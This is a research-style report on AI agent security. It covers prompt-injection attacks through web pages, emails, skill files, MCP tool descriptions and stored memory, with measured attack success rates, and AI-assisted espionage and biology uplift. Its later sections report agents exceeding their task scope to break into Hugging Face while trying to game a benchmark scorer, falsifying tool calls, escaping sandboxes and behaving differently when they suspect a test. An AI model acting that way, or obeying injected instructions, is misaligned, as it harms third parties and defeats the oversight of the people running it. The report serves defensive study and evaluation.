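A prompt injection that deletes customer records needs no outgoing channel, so the trifecta doesn't cover it. Willison (2025) acknowledges in *New prompt injection papers* that the trifecta covers only data theft, and he welcomes the Rule of Two for including changes of state.

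Willison soon found a gap in Meta's rule too, and described it in a note added to *New prompt injection papers*. An agent that reads untrusted material (A) and can change things (C) may do harm even without access to private data or sensitive systems (B), as with the public website. Meta could close this gap by counting the website as a sensitive system, but then almost anything worth changing would be sensitive, and few useful agents could combine A and C without supervision.

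Both rules can also be too strict because they treat each property as either present or absent. An assistant that reads strangers' emails, checks a calendar and replies with a free time has all three properties, even though it might leak nothing more sensitive than a lunch appointment. If a person has to approve every reply, the assistant saves little work. Meta concedes that approval can be disruptive or ineffective for tasks that run in the background, and that users may confirm an action blindly.

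Meta also says its rule doesn't protect against an agent's mistakes or excessive privileges. For example, no outsider misled the agent that deleted the PocketOS database.

### Hidden channels and stored instructions

An agent's outgoing channel can be hard to remove because any web request can carry data in its address. *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* (Willison, 2025) describes how PromptArmor, a security company, attacked Antigravity, Google's coding tool. The researchers hid instructions in tiny type in an online guide. The model collected credentials and code from the user's workspace, then sent them out by opening a malicious website in a browser. Meta's design for a travel assistant guards against this by letting the assistant open only addresses from trusted sources, not ones it constructed itself.

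Another weakness of the Rule of Two is that it applies to one session at a time, while many agents keep notes and instruction files between sessions. On Monday, an agent might read web pages and save notes, which gives it A and C. On Tuesday, it might open private files and send email, which gives it B and C. Each session follows the rule if the notes count as trusted, but the notes could carry an injection from Monday's web pages into Tuesday's session.

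*AutoRedClaw* (2026) tests both halves of such an attack, planting instructions in an agent's stored files and then triggering them. It covers five kinds of files, including memory and user profiles, with 30 cases for each half. Codex failed in 65% of the cases for each half. If the two halves were independent, the whole attack would work about 42% of the time.

Meta allows an agent to switch configurations within a session. For example, the agent might browse the web first and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. This prevents theft, but everything the agent read online stays in its context, so the switch prevents sabotage only if the agent also loses its ability to change or delete anything.

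### What tool protocols add

MCP makes it easy to assemble the trifecta by accident. A user might install one server for private files, another for web search and a third for messages, each reasonable on its own. Willison points out that vendors can fix their own products but can't protect people who mix tools from different sources.

Attackers can also put a prompt injection in a tool's description, which reaches the model before the agent opens any documents. Because the host gives the model the descriptions from all its servers together, a weather server's description could influence how the model uses the email server's tools. Reviewing the description once isn't enough, because the server can often change it later.

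An attacker who takes over a server that hosts an agent's tools can put instructions in the server's results and read whatever the model enters in the tools' input fields. For example, if a weather tool accepts any text as the name of a city, the attacker could instruct the model to enter part of a price list instead.

An attack can also succeed when the server works as intended. A few weeks before Willison's June 2025 post, researchers reported such an attack on GitHub's official MCP server. The server let an agent read public issues, which are bug reports and requests that any outsider can file. It also let the agent read the user's private projects and create pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. An attacker could file a public issue containing instructions for the agent to copy information from a private project into a pull request, where the attacker could read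 it.

One server therefore provided all three parts of the trifecta. The attacker didn't have to alter a tool description or break into the server, because the user's access covered both the public issue and the private code. A credential limited to the public project would have stopped the attack when the agent tried to open the private one.

### How often attacks succeed

*ClawSafety* (Wei, Zhang et al., 2026) measured attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that attracted millions of users early in 2026. People run it on their own computers and can connect it to their files, email and cryptocurrency wallets. The researchers built 120 simulated cases from five kinds of work, including finance, healthcare and law. Each case hid the attack in a workspace instruction file called a skill, in an email from an apparently trusted sender, or on a web page. The attack appeared only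 after more than 40 turns of ordinary conversation, and it counted as successful only if the agent completed the harmful action.

| Successful attacks on OpenClaw | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Kimi K2.5 | DeepSeek V3 | GPT-5.1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill files | 55.0% | 72.5% | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.0% | 75.5% |
| Email | 45.0% | 55.0% | 60.0% | 67.5% | 75.0% | 60.5% |
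| Web pages | 20.0% | 37.5% | 45.0% | 52.5% | 60.0% | 43.0% |
| Overall | 40.0% | 55.0% | 60.8% | 67.5% | 75.0% | 59.7% |

The paper's averages for the three channels are 69.4%, 60.5% and 38.4%. They include Claude Sonnet 4.6 three times because the researchers also ran it in two other agent frameworks, for a total of 2,520 trials. The averages in the table include each model once.

All five models were most vulnerable to skill files, which agents treat as operating procedures, and least vulnerable to web pages. Success rates also varied with the attack's goal. Attacks that aimed to steal data succeeded 65% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 93% against GPT-5.1. Attacks that aimed to make the agent forward a credential or take a destructive action never succeeded against Sonnet, but succeeded 60% to 63% of the time against GPT-5.1.

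One of the other frameworks, NemoClaw, adds network controls and file isolation, but Sonnet's overall failure rate with it was 45.8%, no better than with OpenClaw. One likely reason is that an attack could count as complete when stolen data appeared in a draft email, which network controls would not prevent.

A public competition produced much lower rates. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. The security company Gray Swan ran the competition with AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave it out of its final message. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

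The two studies' results differ partly because the competition counted every failed draft, while Wei and colleagues refined their attacks before running the benchmark. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 attacks that had already worked on some model, the success rate rose to 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 53% for Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model.

Dziemian and colleagues consider their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action to aim for. But requiring attacks to hide the action lowered the rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in roughly half of those. If an agent conceals a bank transfer, the user may not learn of it until the money is gone.

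### Which kind of access is easiest to attack?

The answer depends on the test. The figures below leave out safeguards designed specifically against prompt injection.

| Test | Tool use | Coding | Computer use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues, 13 models, per attempt | 4.82% | 2.51% | 3.13% |
| Anthropic, Fable 5.1, fixed attacks, after 15 tries | 0.0% | 0.3% | 4.1% |
| Anthropic, Fable 5.1, adaptive attackers, per attempt | Not reported | 56.87% | 0.07% |

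Here, tool use means calling separate functions, such as one that sends email, while computer use means operating a screen with a mouse and keyboard. Agents were most vulnerable in tool use in the competition, in computer use in the test with fixed attacks, and by far in coding under adaptive attack. The adaptive tests also used different attackers for coding and computer use, so their results don't show that clicking through a website is generally safer than running code.

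Anthropic notes that attackers could reach a browser agent through any web page, embedded document or advertisement, and that the agent can fill in forms, click buttons and download files. In the September system card, 2.64% of attempted attacks on browser agents succeeded against Fable 5.1 without safeguards. None succeeded with auto mode, which checks both what the model reads and what it is about to do.

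Comparisons between companies are harder. On the fixed attacks, Fable 5.1 failed in 1.0% of cases after 15 tries. The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, failed in 9.2%, and most others failed in 24% to 53%. Gray Swan ran this test, but Anthropic chose which of its models to report. It omitted models targeted in recent competitions, saying that attackers had tailored attacks to them. VentureBeat found in spring 2026 that Anthropic published injection rates for four kinds of access, OpenAI published one for known attacks through connectors, and Google published none. Anthropic has since released a successor to Fable 5.1, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

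### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

A fixed test replays a list of known attacks, while an adaptive attacker changes each attempt based on the result of the last. Willison's *New prompt injection papers* summarises *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 study by 14 researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally been reported to stop nearly all attacks. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, and human attackers in a competition defeated all 12.

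The success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 5 depends heavily on the attacker. When Anthropic released the model, The Decoder reported a failure rate of 2.0% after 15 tries on Gray Swan's fixed attacks. By September, the rate was 4.8% on a larger version of the test, with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. In a separate coding test with 40 scenarios, an automated attacker succeeded in 2.68% of its attempts. Gray Swan then trained a stronger attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, and it succeeded in 90.93% of attempts on the same scenarios.

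Anthropic regards the stronger attacker as a stress test, because Gray Swan trained it on the scenarios it later attacked and gave it 200 attempts at each. Most real attackers don't know exactly how a company has set up its agent, and repeated failures might expose them. But many companies use the same commercial coding agents, so an attacker can buy one and practise in private.

Repeated attempts matter even when the attacker learns nothing from them. If each attempt has the same independent chance of success, then:

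Chance that at least one attempt works = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here p is the chance that one attempt works and n is the number of attempts. VentureBeat reported that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface worked 17.8% of the time. By the formula, at least one of 25 attempts should succeed in more than 99% of cases, but the measured figure after 200 attempts was 78.6%, so the attempts were not independent. Attacks probably failed almost every time in some scenarios and succeeded quickly in others, so a low average can hide a few tasks that are easy to attack.

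Safeguards reduced these rates but did not make the agents safe from a persistent attacker. Anthropic's probes, which check tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them, cut the stronger attacker's success rate against Opus 5 from 90.93% to 18.21%. The attacker still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios. Auto mode's perfect result in the browser test is weaker evidence of safety than it appears, because the attacks were originally developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and had not been adapted to defeat auto mode.

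The results for Fable 5.1 need particular care because a filter passes requests that look like hacking to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. All the successful attacks in the stronger coding test came through Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to one. This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the others, because the filter may have sent the most dangerous requests to Opus 4.8.

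The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-week public contest that pays people to attack agents in the harnesses companies actually use. This should give a better idea of how whole products perform, since an attacker has to defeat both the model and its safeguards.

### Separating data from actions

Another approach is to assume some injections will fool a model and limit what it can then do. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper, introduced CaMeL, a design that keeps untrusted data from influencing which actions an agent takes. Willison had seen little progress against prompt injection in the two and a half years before the paper.

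In the supplier example, such a design would use two models. The first receives only the manager's request and writes a plan: read the proposal, summarise it and send any questions to the supplier's address in the contact list. The second reads the proposal but has no tools, so it can only return text. Ordinary software carries out the plan and tracks which information came from the proposal.

The hidden instructions may still fool the second model, but it can't open the price list, and the plan contains no step that does. If the proposal gives a different reply address, the software can reject it because the address must come from the contact list. These defences don't depend on recognising the attack, so new wording doesn't help the attacker add a step. Dziemian and colleagues call for such designs because one attack template, with only small changes, worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios.

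Separation doesn't stop false information, however. Wei and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on three similar web pages. Two contained an order, which Sonnet refused to follow. The third contained no order, only a false claim about a company's systems, and Sonnet copied the claim into a report for a vice president. Three cases are too few to establish a general pattern, but a system like CaMeL could make the same mistake, because copying facts from the page was part of the task.

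Some tasks also can't be planned before the agent reads the untrusted material. If a developer asks an agent to fix whatever bug a public issue describes, the outsider's text has to influence which files the agent changes. A strict separation would make the agent much less useful for such work. Loosening it would let the outsider influence the agent's actions again, though the software could still block the agent's access to private projects and passwords.

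Someone also has to decide which sources to trust. Attacks on OpenClaw succeeded most often through skill files, and a design that accepts those files as the user's own instructions would let an attack alter the plan. Separating trusted files from untrusted ones works only if the agent notices when a trusted file has changed. Wei and colleagues also found that Sonnet read and refused a malicious script that arrived as a new file, but ran an equivalent script without inspecting it when it replaced an existing file.

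Developers have to build this separation into their products, so it doesn't protect someone who connects an inbox, private files and a web browser to an ordinary assistant. Willison still advises those users to avoid the trifecta.

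## What do tools add for people who intend serious harm?

Tools add most when the whole crime takes place on computers. A chat assistant can explain an intrusion or write software for one, while an agent can carry it out. For propagandists and fraudsters, tools mainly help them reach more people, because a model's text is already persuasive without tools. People who want biological weapons have gained less, because they still need materials, a laboratory and practical skill.

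A malicious user can misuse an agent more easily than an outsider who hides instructions in a document, because the user instructs the agent directly and can often choose its tools.

### Harm through text alone

A chat assistant that can only write can still be unsafe. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. Each participant had a text conversation with a model or a person, without being told which. On British policy questions, the models moved opinions by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, while elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3 points.

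In the last experiment, participants chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Talking to a model raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, more than three times the 6.6 pence that professional fundraisers achieved.

The models seem to have an advantage because they write more and reply faster. They wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When limited to human length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. False claims were linked to about as much persuasion as true ones, which helps people who are willing to lie.

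Five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations. This fading matters less to a fraudster, who may need only one payment.

The participants in these experiments had agreed to chat with a stranger for money. A propagandist or fraudster has to find an audience first, and software around the model can help with that. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese app studio that built more than 20 dating apps and had Claude play over 4,700 invented people. In two weeks of April 2026, these personas talked to at least 25,000 users and produced about 2.36 million messages. At the debaters' pace of one reply every 95 seconds, writing that many messages in two weeks would take more than 500 people working eight hours a day.

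Claude only wrote text in those conversations, and the studio's own software delivered it. Hired workers handled video calls, which the personas could not do. In another case, Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency. Between them, these sites carried at least 8,913 articles in roughly 20 languages, few of which drew much visible response. Tools increase the scale of persuasion campaigns and reduce their labour costs, but they don't guarantee an audience.

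Technical knowledge can also be dangerous as plain text. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on computer-based biology tasks that could have harmful uses. Access to language models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. That is about a 3.4-fold increase, so the paper's figure of 4.16 times more accurate appears to be an odds ratio. Many of the tasks were short-answer questions, for which a chat assistant is enough.

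Malicious software is text too, and writing it is the most common use of AI among the attackers Anthropic has caught. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed a year of the company's investigations. According to a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of the 832 banned accounts used AI for this kind of work.

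One Iranian group did such work through free accounts on Claude's ordinary chat website. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic found that its safeguards worked less consistently when the group split the work into small pieces. The group used Claude to build and test its software, but people still had to run the live attacks.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign in which an agent did much of that remaining work. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

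The operators chose the targets and told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms testing defences. Their software divided each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own, then gave them to several copies of Claude. Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

People still decided when to move from surveying a network to attacking it, whether to use stolen credentials to go further, and which data to keep. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. The operators also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes claimed to have credentials that didn't work or presented public information as an important discovery.

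The 80% to 90% estimate calls for some caution. Anthropic based it on the number and timing of requests, and the report doesn't define a unit of work. An agent may need thousands of requests to survey a network, while a person can choose the target in one sentence. The AI could therefore have performed most of the actions while people made most of the important decisions. Anthropic also couldn't see any work the attackers did without Claude.

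Outsiders could check little of the report because it names no victims and lists none of the technical traces that investigators normally share. Rebholz (2025), writing for the security company Evoke Security, mentioned a controversy over the report and concluded that AI was making attacks faster but not inventing new techniques. Anthropic's account supports this, since the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source security tools. Familiar attacks can still do more damage if they cost less. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) argues that agents are already strong enough to change attackers' economics.

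### Cases since then

Anthropic's 2026 report covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026 and includes technical traces for many of the cases. Smaller groups now run campaigns of a similar size.

| Operation | People behind it | Targets | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 espionage campaign | Chinese state-sponsored group | About 30 | A handful of intrusions |
| Attacks on European political organisations | One French-speaking activist | 42 | Internal access to at least 14 |
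| Espionage from Hunan province | Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 | Access to systems or data at three or more |
| Espionage focused on Ukraine | Suspected Russian state group | More than 20 | Email records from at least eight organisations |

These figures show that one person with agents can attack dozens of organisations, which Anthropic believes would previously have taken a team. It doesn't follow that lone activists are better at this than governments, because Anthropic chose notable cases and the groups attacked different kinds of targets.

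The cases also show how little time defenders may have. One criminal went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Another took login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

However, more autonomy doesn't always mean more damage. Anthropic notes that a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. People still chose the targets and decided how to profit from them, unlike in cases where agents attacked systems without instructions.

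### How much do the tools contribute?

How much a tool adds depends on what the model can already do. In research that Anthropic described in June 2025, six models attacked ten simulated networks. None completed a full attack without Incalmo, a toolkit that handled much of the technical detail. With it, models succeeded on nine of the ten networks.

Later models needed the toolkit less. Anthropic compared Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 when each had only a shell and standard security software. The older model stopped before it found a target, while the newer one found one and identified its weakness. Restricting specialised attack tools therefore becomes less useful as models improve, because a better model can do the same work with ordinary tools.

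Removing one general-purpose tool may not help much either. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), researchers removed some of the tools that agents used to run code and edit files during cybersecurity tests. Scores fell only slightly because the agents usually found simple workarounds, although one model struggled without its shell. The paper recommends that future tests also stop agents from running shell commands through Python code.

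In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what an agent adds to human skill. They matched 40 security testers in pairs by experience. One member of each pair could use Claude Code running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, while the other had no AI. Everyone had eight hours to find weaknesses in identical practice networks.

The testers with the agent found more weaknesses and got further into the network than those without it. They also attacked systems outside the permitted area much more often. But on its own, the same agent failed to gain a foothold on any internal machine, and the highest-scoring individual worked without AI. In this test, the agent added to human skill but didn't replace it, although a stronger model might have done better alone.

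None of these tests compares a chat assistant with an agent. Asking a text-only model to break into a network would prove little, because it can't connect to one. A better experiment would give one group of people a chat assistant and another an agent. Yu and colleagues' control group had no AI, so some of the benefit they measured could have come from advice rather than tools.

The best-supported claim is that tools make cyberattacks faster, cheaper and easier to run on many targets at once. They also lower the skill needed, though how much is uncertain. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) points out that earlier attack tools were limited to people who could operate them and understand the results. An agent can do some of the operating and interpreting, but the attackers in 2025 still had to recognise their agent's false claims.

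### Where biology is different

A biological attack requires some physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could help novices with that work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together model the process of making a virus. Everyone could search the web, and half could also use leading language models without the usual safety filters.

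Only 4 of the 77 people with language models completed the main sequence (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the web (6.6%). People with models did somewhat better on most individual tasks. When the researchers combined the results, they estimated that a model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because videos can show how to do manual work.

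This is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but weaker evidence about current models, which are much more capable. Because so few people finished, the trial could also have missed a substantial effect on completion.

Design software might help with an earlier stage. *DRYLAB-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models to propose small changes to proteins that could make them more dangerous, then scored the proposals against existing laboratory measurements. Without tools, 21.4% of the proposals ranked in the most dangerous tenth of measured changes, about twice what random choice would produce. With biological design tools and several rounds of revision, the share rose to 23.5%.

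The average risk score rose more clearly, from 0.359 to 0.475, where zero is the average measured change. But the models had most of this ability before they had tools. Part of the increase may also come from the extra rounds, since the control runs without tools were too noisy to separate the two effects. Making a working weapon would take much more than one high-scoring change to a protein.

Laboratory robots could reduce the need for hands-on skill. In Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues' *ABC-Bench* (2026), agents with a shell, web search and a robot simulator wrote instructions for a robot that moves small amounts of liquid. Two models scored 100% in every run, while human experts averaged 20%. The researchers then tried scripts by OpenAI's o4-mini-high on a real robot, and all three attempts correctly joined pieces of DNA.

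The model controlled that robot only through a person, who supplied photographs, explained where the materials were, ran the scripts and reported any errors. This worked better than the simulated tests, probably because the agents in the simulator didn't always check their own work. A chat assistant with a cooperative person may therefore be nearly as useful as an agent for this step, although that person still needs a robot and the right materials.

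Direct connections between design software and automated laboratories are beginning to appear, though according to *BioFirewall* (2026) they are typically still mock-ups or dry runs. OpenAI nevertheless launched ChatGPT agent with extra safeguards against biological misuse.

People who already have a laboratory can benefit more from text than novices can. In the five biological cases in Anthropic's 2026 report, working scientists used Claude for tasks such as planning research, analysing data and drafting grant applications. One user produced a complete application for research on a family of dangerous viruses in about an hour. Anthropic doesn't claim that these scientists intended harm, and it doesn't treat the cases as evidence of an imminent attack.

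The need for physical testing limits other weapons programmes too. A group in Yemen used several copies of Claude Code to develop rocket guidance software, then launched a rocket. The test apparently failed, and within hours the group asked Claude why.

In biology, tools mainly make computer work faster and reduce the expertise it requires. There is little evidence that they have made physical work much cheaper or easier to do on a large scale. That could change if laboratories accept orders directly from agents without checking who sent them.

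### Attackers who bring their own tools

A provider can restrict the tools in its own products, but attackers can connect a model to other tools. In the 2025 campaign, the attackers built MCP servers that linked Claude to open-source security software. Several later groups used frameworks that anyone can download, such as PentAGI. Stein found that AI helps to write most new MCP servers, which suggests that such connections are also getting easier to build.

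Under these conditions, a provider that removed the shell from its coding agent would do little to prevent espionage, because an organised attacker could add another shell in an afternoon. The restriction might still prevent accidents, but it would inconvenience every honest programmer who used the agent.

Attackers can also change models. Yu and colleagues ran Anthropic's Claude Code on a DeepSeek model, which they chose partly because it rarely refused authorised security work. In one of Anthropic's biological cases, a platform for researchers sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. A consultant built a surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service that runs on local models, so banning the consultant's Claude account didn't shut it down.

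But a replacement may be less capable. Anthropic's filters kept a researcher who was studying a dangerous flu virus on its weakest models, and the company judged that those models gave mainly clerical help. Some attackers also try hard to get the best models. One criminal group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days with the stated goal of getting access to an unreleased version of Claude. It would have had little reason to seek that access if the models it already had were just as good.

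A provider that hosts a model can also monitor how people use it, even when those people supply their own tools. Anthropic's detection systems eventually flagged the sustained activity of the 2025 campaign. But banning accounts may only delay misuse. The operator of the biological research platform regained access within days.

The objection is therefore convincing about tools but less so about models. Limits on tool connections mainly restrict honest users, because attackers can build their own connections. Refusals, monitoring and identity checks can hinder attackers too, but only while the models available elsewhere are worse.

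## Can agents cause large-scale harm without being told to?

Agents have broken into real organisations' systems without any user or attacker asking them to, once on a large scale. In July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The known damage was limited, and there is no confirmed case of agents causing a catastrophe on their own.

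### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well models can attack software. Each task gives an agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company ran the test without some of the safeguards it uses in its public products, to see what the models could do.

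OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but failed. The fullest account of the agents' behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, which evaluates AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and studied the records of about 1,300 agents.

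They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. The next day, agents got into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained credentials and some internal data. They also gained the equivalent of administrator access to a cluster, a group of computers managed as one system.

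Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that the intruder had altered public models or datasets. The company still had to rebuild the affected computers and replace its credentials. It knew that autonomous agents had carried out the attack, but not which model they ran on or who was behind them. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, four days after the disclosure. By then, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

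### Why the agents attacked

The agents had instructions to attack software, but each was supposed to attack only its assigned target. Many recognised that Hugging Face was outside the task. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

Many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents looked for a way to pass without solving the task.

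The agents soon found another way to produce the correct flags. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags, and the attack on Hugging Face gained them nothing.

METR infers that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, and that stealing answers was a lesser motive. It used AI tools to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' earlier attempts. When limited to one main motive per agent, the tools classified about 60% as interested in the scorer and about 30% as interested in solutions or earlier attempts.

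OpenAI puts more weight on agents trying to look up solutions. The two explanations overlap, since another agent's attempt could reveal both an answer and how the scorer treated it. In both, the agents harmed Hugging Face as a by-product of trying to get a passing score.

The transcripts were so long that METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of them, which weakens this evidence. METR caught errors in the model's analysis and could not rule out deception. About 7% of the transcripts also contained tool calls that agents had deliberately falsified, although the cases METR found were obvious, small-scale tests.

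Some agents refused to take part. One called the attack "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't." Another paused because it had no authority to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then continued when a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. While breaking into the company's servers, the group also rejected a proposal to email a dataset's owner because it would be social engineering. According to METR, ethical doubts very rarely limited what the agents did.

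### What the attack needed

The agents used four affordances, two of which OpenAI had not meant to provide.

| Affordance | What OpenAI intended | Was it necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Network | No direct internet access | Yes, but the agents obtained it themselves |
| Code execution | Allowed inside a sandbox | Yes |
| Contact with other agents | None between separate tasks | Probably not for a break-in, but probably for one this large |
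| Computing time | Several days for many agents | Probably, for a long search and a coordinated attack |

An agent needs some connection to another company's servers to enter them, and it needs to run code to develop and test an attack. OpenAI concluded that withholding direct internet access "proved insufficient" because the agents could reach shared services that had outside connections.

Individual agents made the most important discoveries. One found the credentials and later the first way to read data from Hugging Face's servers, and another was the first to run code there. These discoveries led to a mass attack through the message board. The share of agents on the board taking part rose from about 20% to more than 90% after one confirmed it could read the company's files.

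The discoverers also had help, since another agent's request started the search for credentials. METR believes the group reached milestones on its wider projects that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. It is unclear whether a single agent would have broken into Hugging Face.

Agents with more computing time were more likely to join the message board. Early on 12 July, many agents stopped at once for unknown reasons, including all eleven that METR identified as the main coordinators. Activity had fallen sharply by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. This suggests that the attack depended on continued computing time, although the lack of useful results probably also contributed to the decline.

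In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they had the instructions and harness of a commercial product. The tests did not rerun the evaluation and remove one affordance at a time, as a controlled experiment would. Still, they show that what an agent can reach is only part of the explanation, and that its instructions and harness also affect whether it tries to go further.

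### Break-ins by Claude models

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases in which a Claude model entered a real organisation's systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), also from Anthropic, adds a fourth, from January 2026. In all four, the model had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

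Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or worse severity. Four cases in 481 million is about one in 120 million, but this rate understates the danger when a model has an internet connection and a reason to attack something. The search covered many kinds of transcripts, and in most of them the model probably had neither.

The rate was much higher in a test that provided both. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines an evaluation in which the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge with internet access deliberately switched on and safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations. This figure comes from few runs in an unusual setting, so it can't be applied to everyday use either.

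### Tests in a weakened sandbox

Developers can test for this tendency before they release a model. Anthropic gives models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes and places something outside the sandbox that would help them finish. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 was less prone to escape in controlled tests.

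A model can leave the sandbox without misusing what it finds. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) reports that recent Claude models reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases, but went on to misbehave far less often than earlier models. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) gives the range as 21% to 32% and reports that models misused what they found in 0.6% to 1.6% of scenarios. The low misuse rate is encouraging, but the sandbox has still failed if an agent opens a confidential file outside it, even if the agent does nothing more.

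Anthropic weakened these sandboxes on purpose, so the rates don't apply directly to well-secured ones, but they suggest what a model might do if it came across an accidental gap. During outside testing of Mythos 5.1, a partner saw the model exploit a sandbox vulnerability to read files beyond its environment. Anthropic rated the incident low severity.

Simple measures greatly reduced how often models reached outside the sandbox. O’Rahilly and Kaviani tested a clear description of the sandbox and its rules, an automatic check of each action before it ran, and tools for viewing and reporting weaknesses. The best result was a 96% reduction, which would lower a rate of 30% to 1.2%.

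### When a model suspects a test

A model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own investigations found Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to be the most aware of their situation among its recent models. Anthropic acknowledges that awareness of being tested affects its confidence in a model's safety.

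Anthropic checks whether a model suspects it is being tested, even when the model doesn't say so. cheema reports that the model's internal activity linked this suspicion to a choice it made in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, including whether it makes the model act better or worse.

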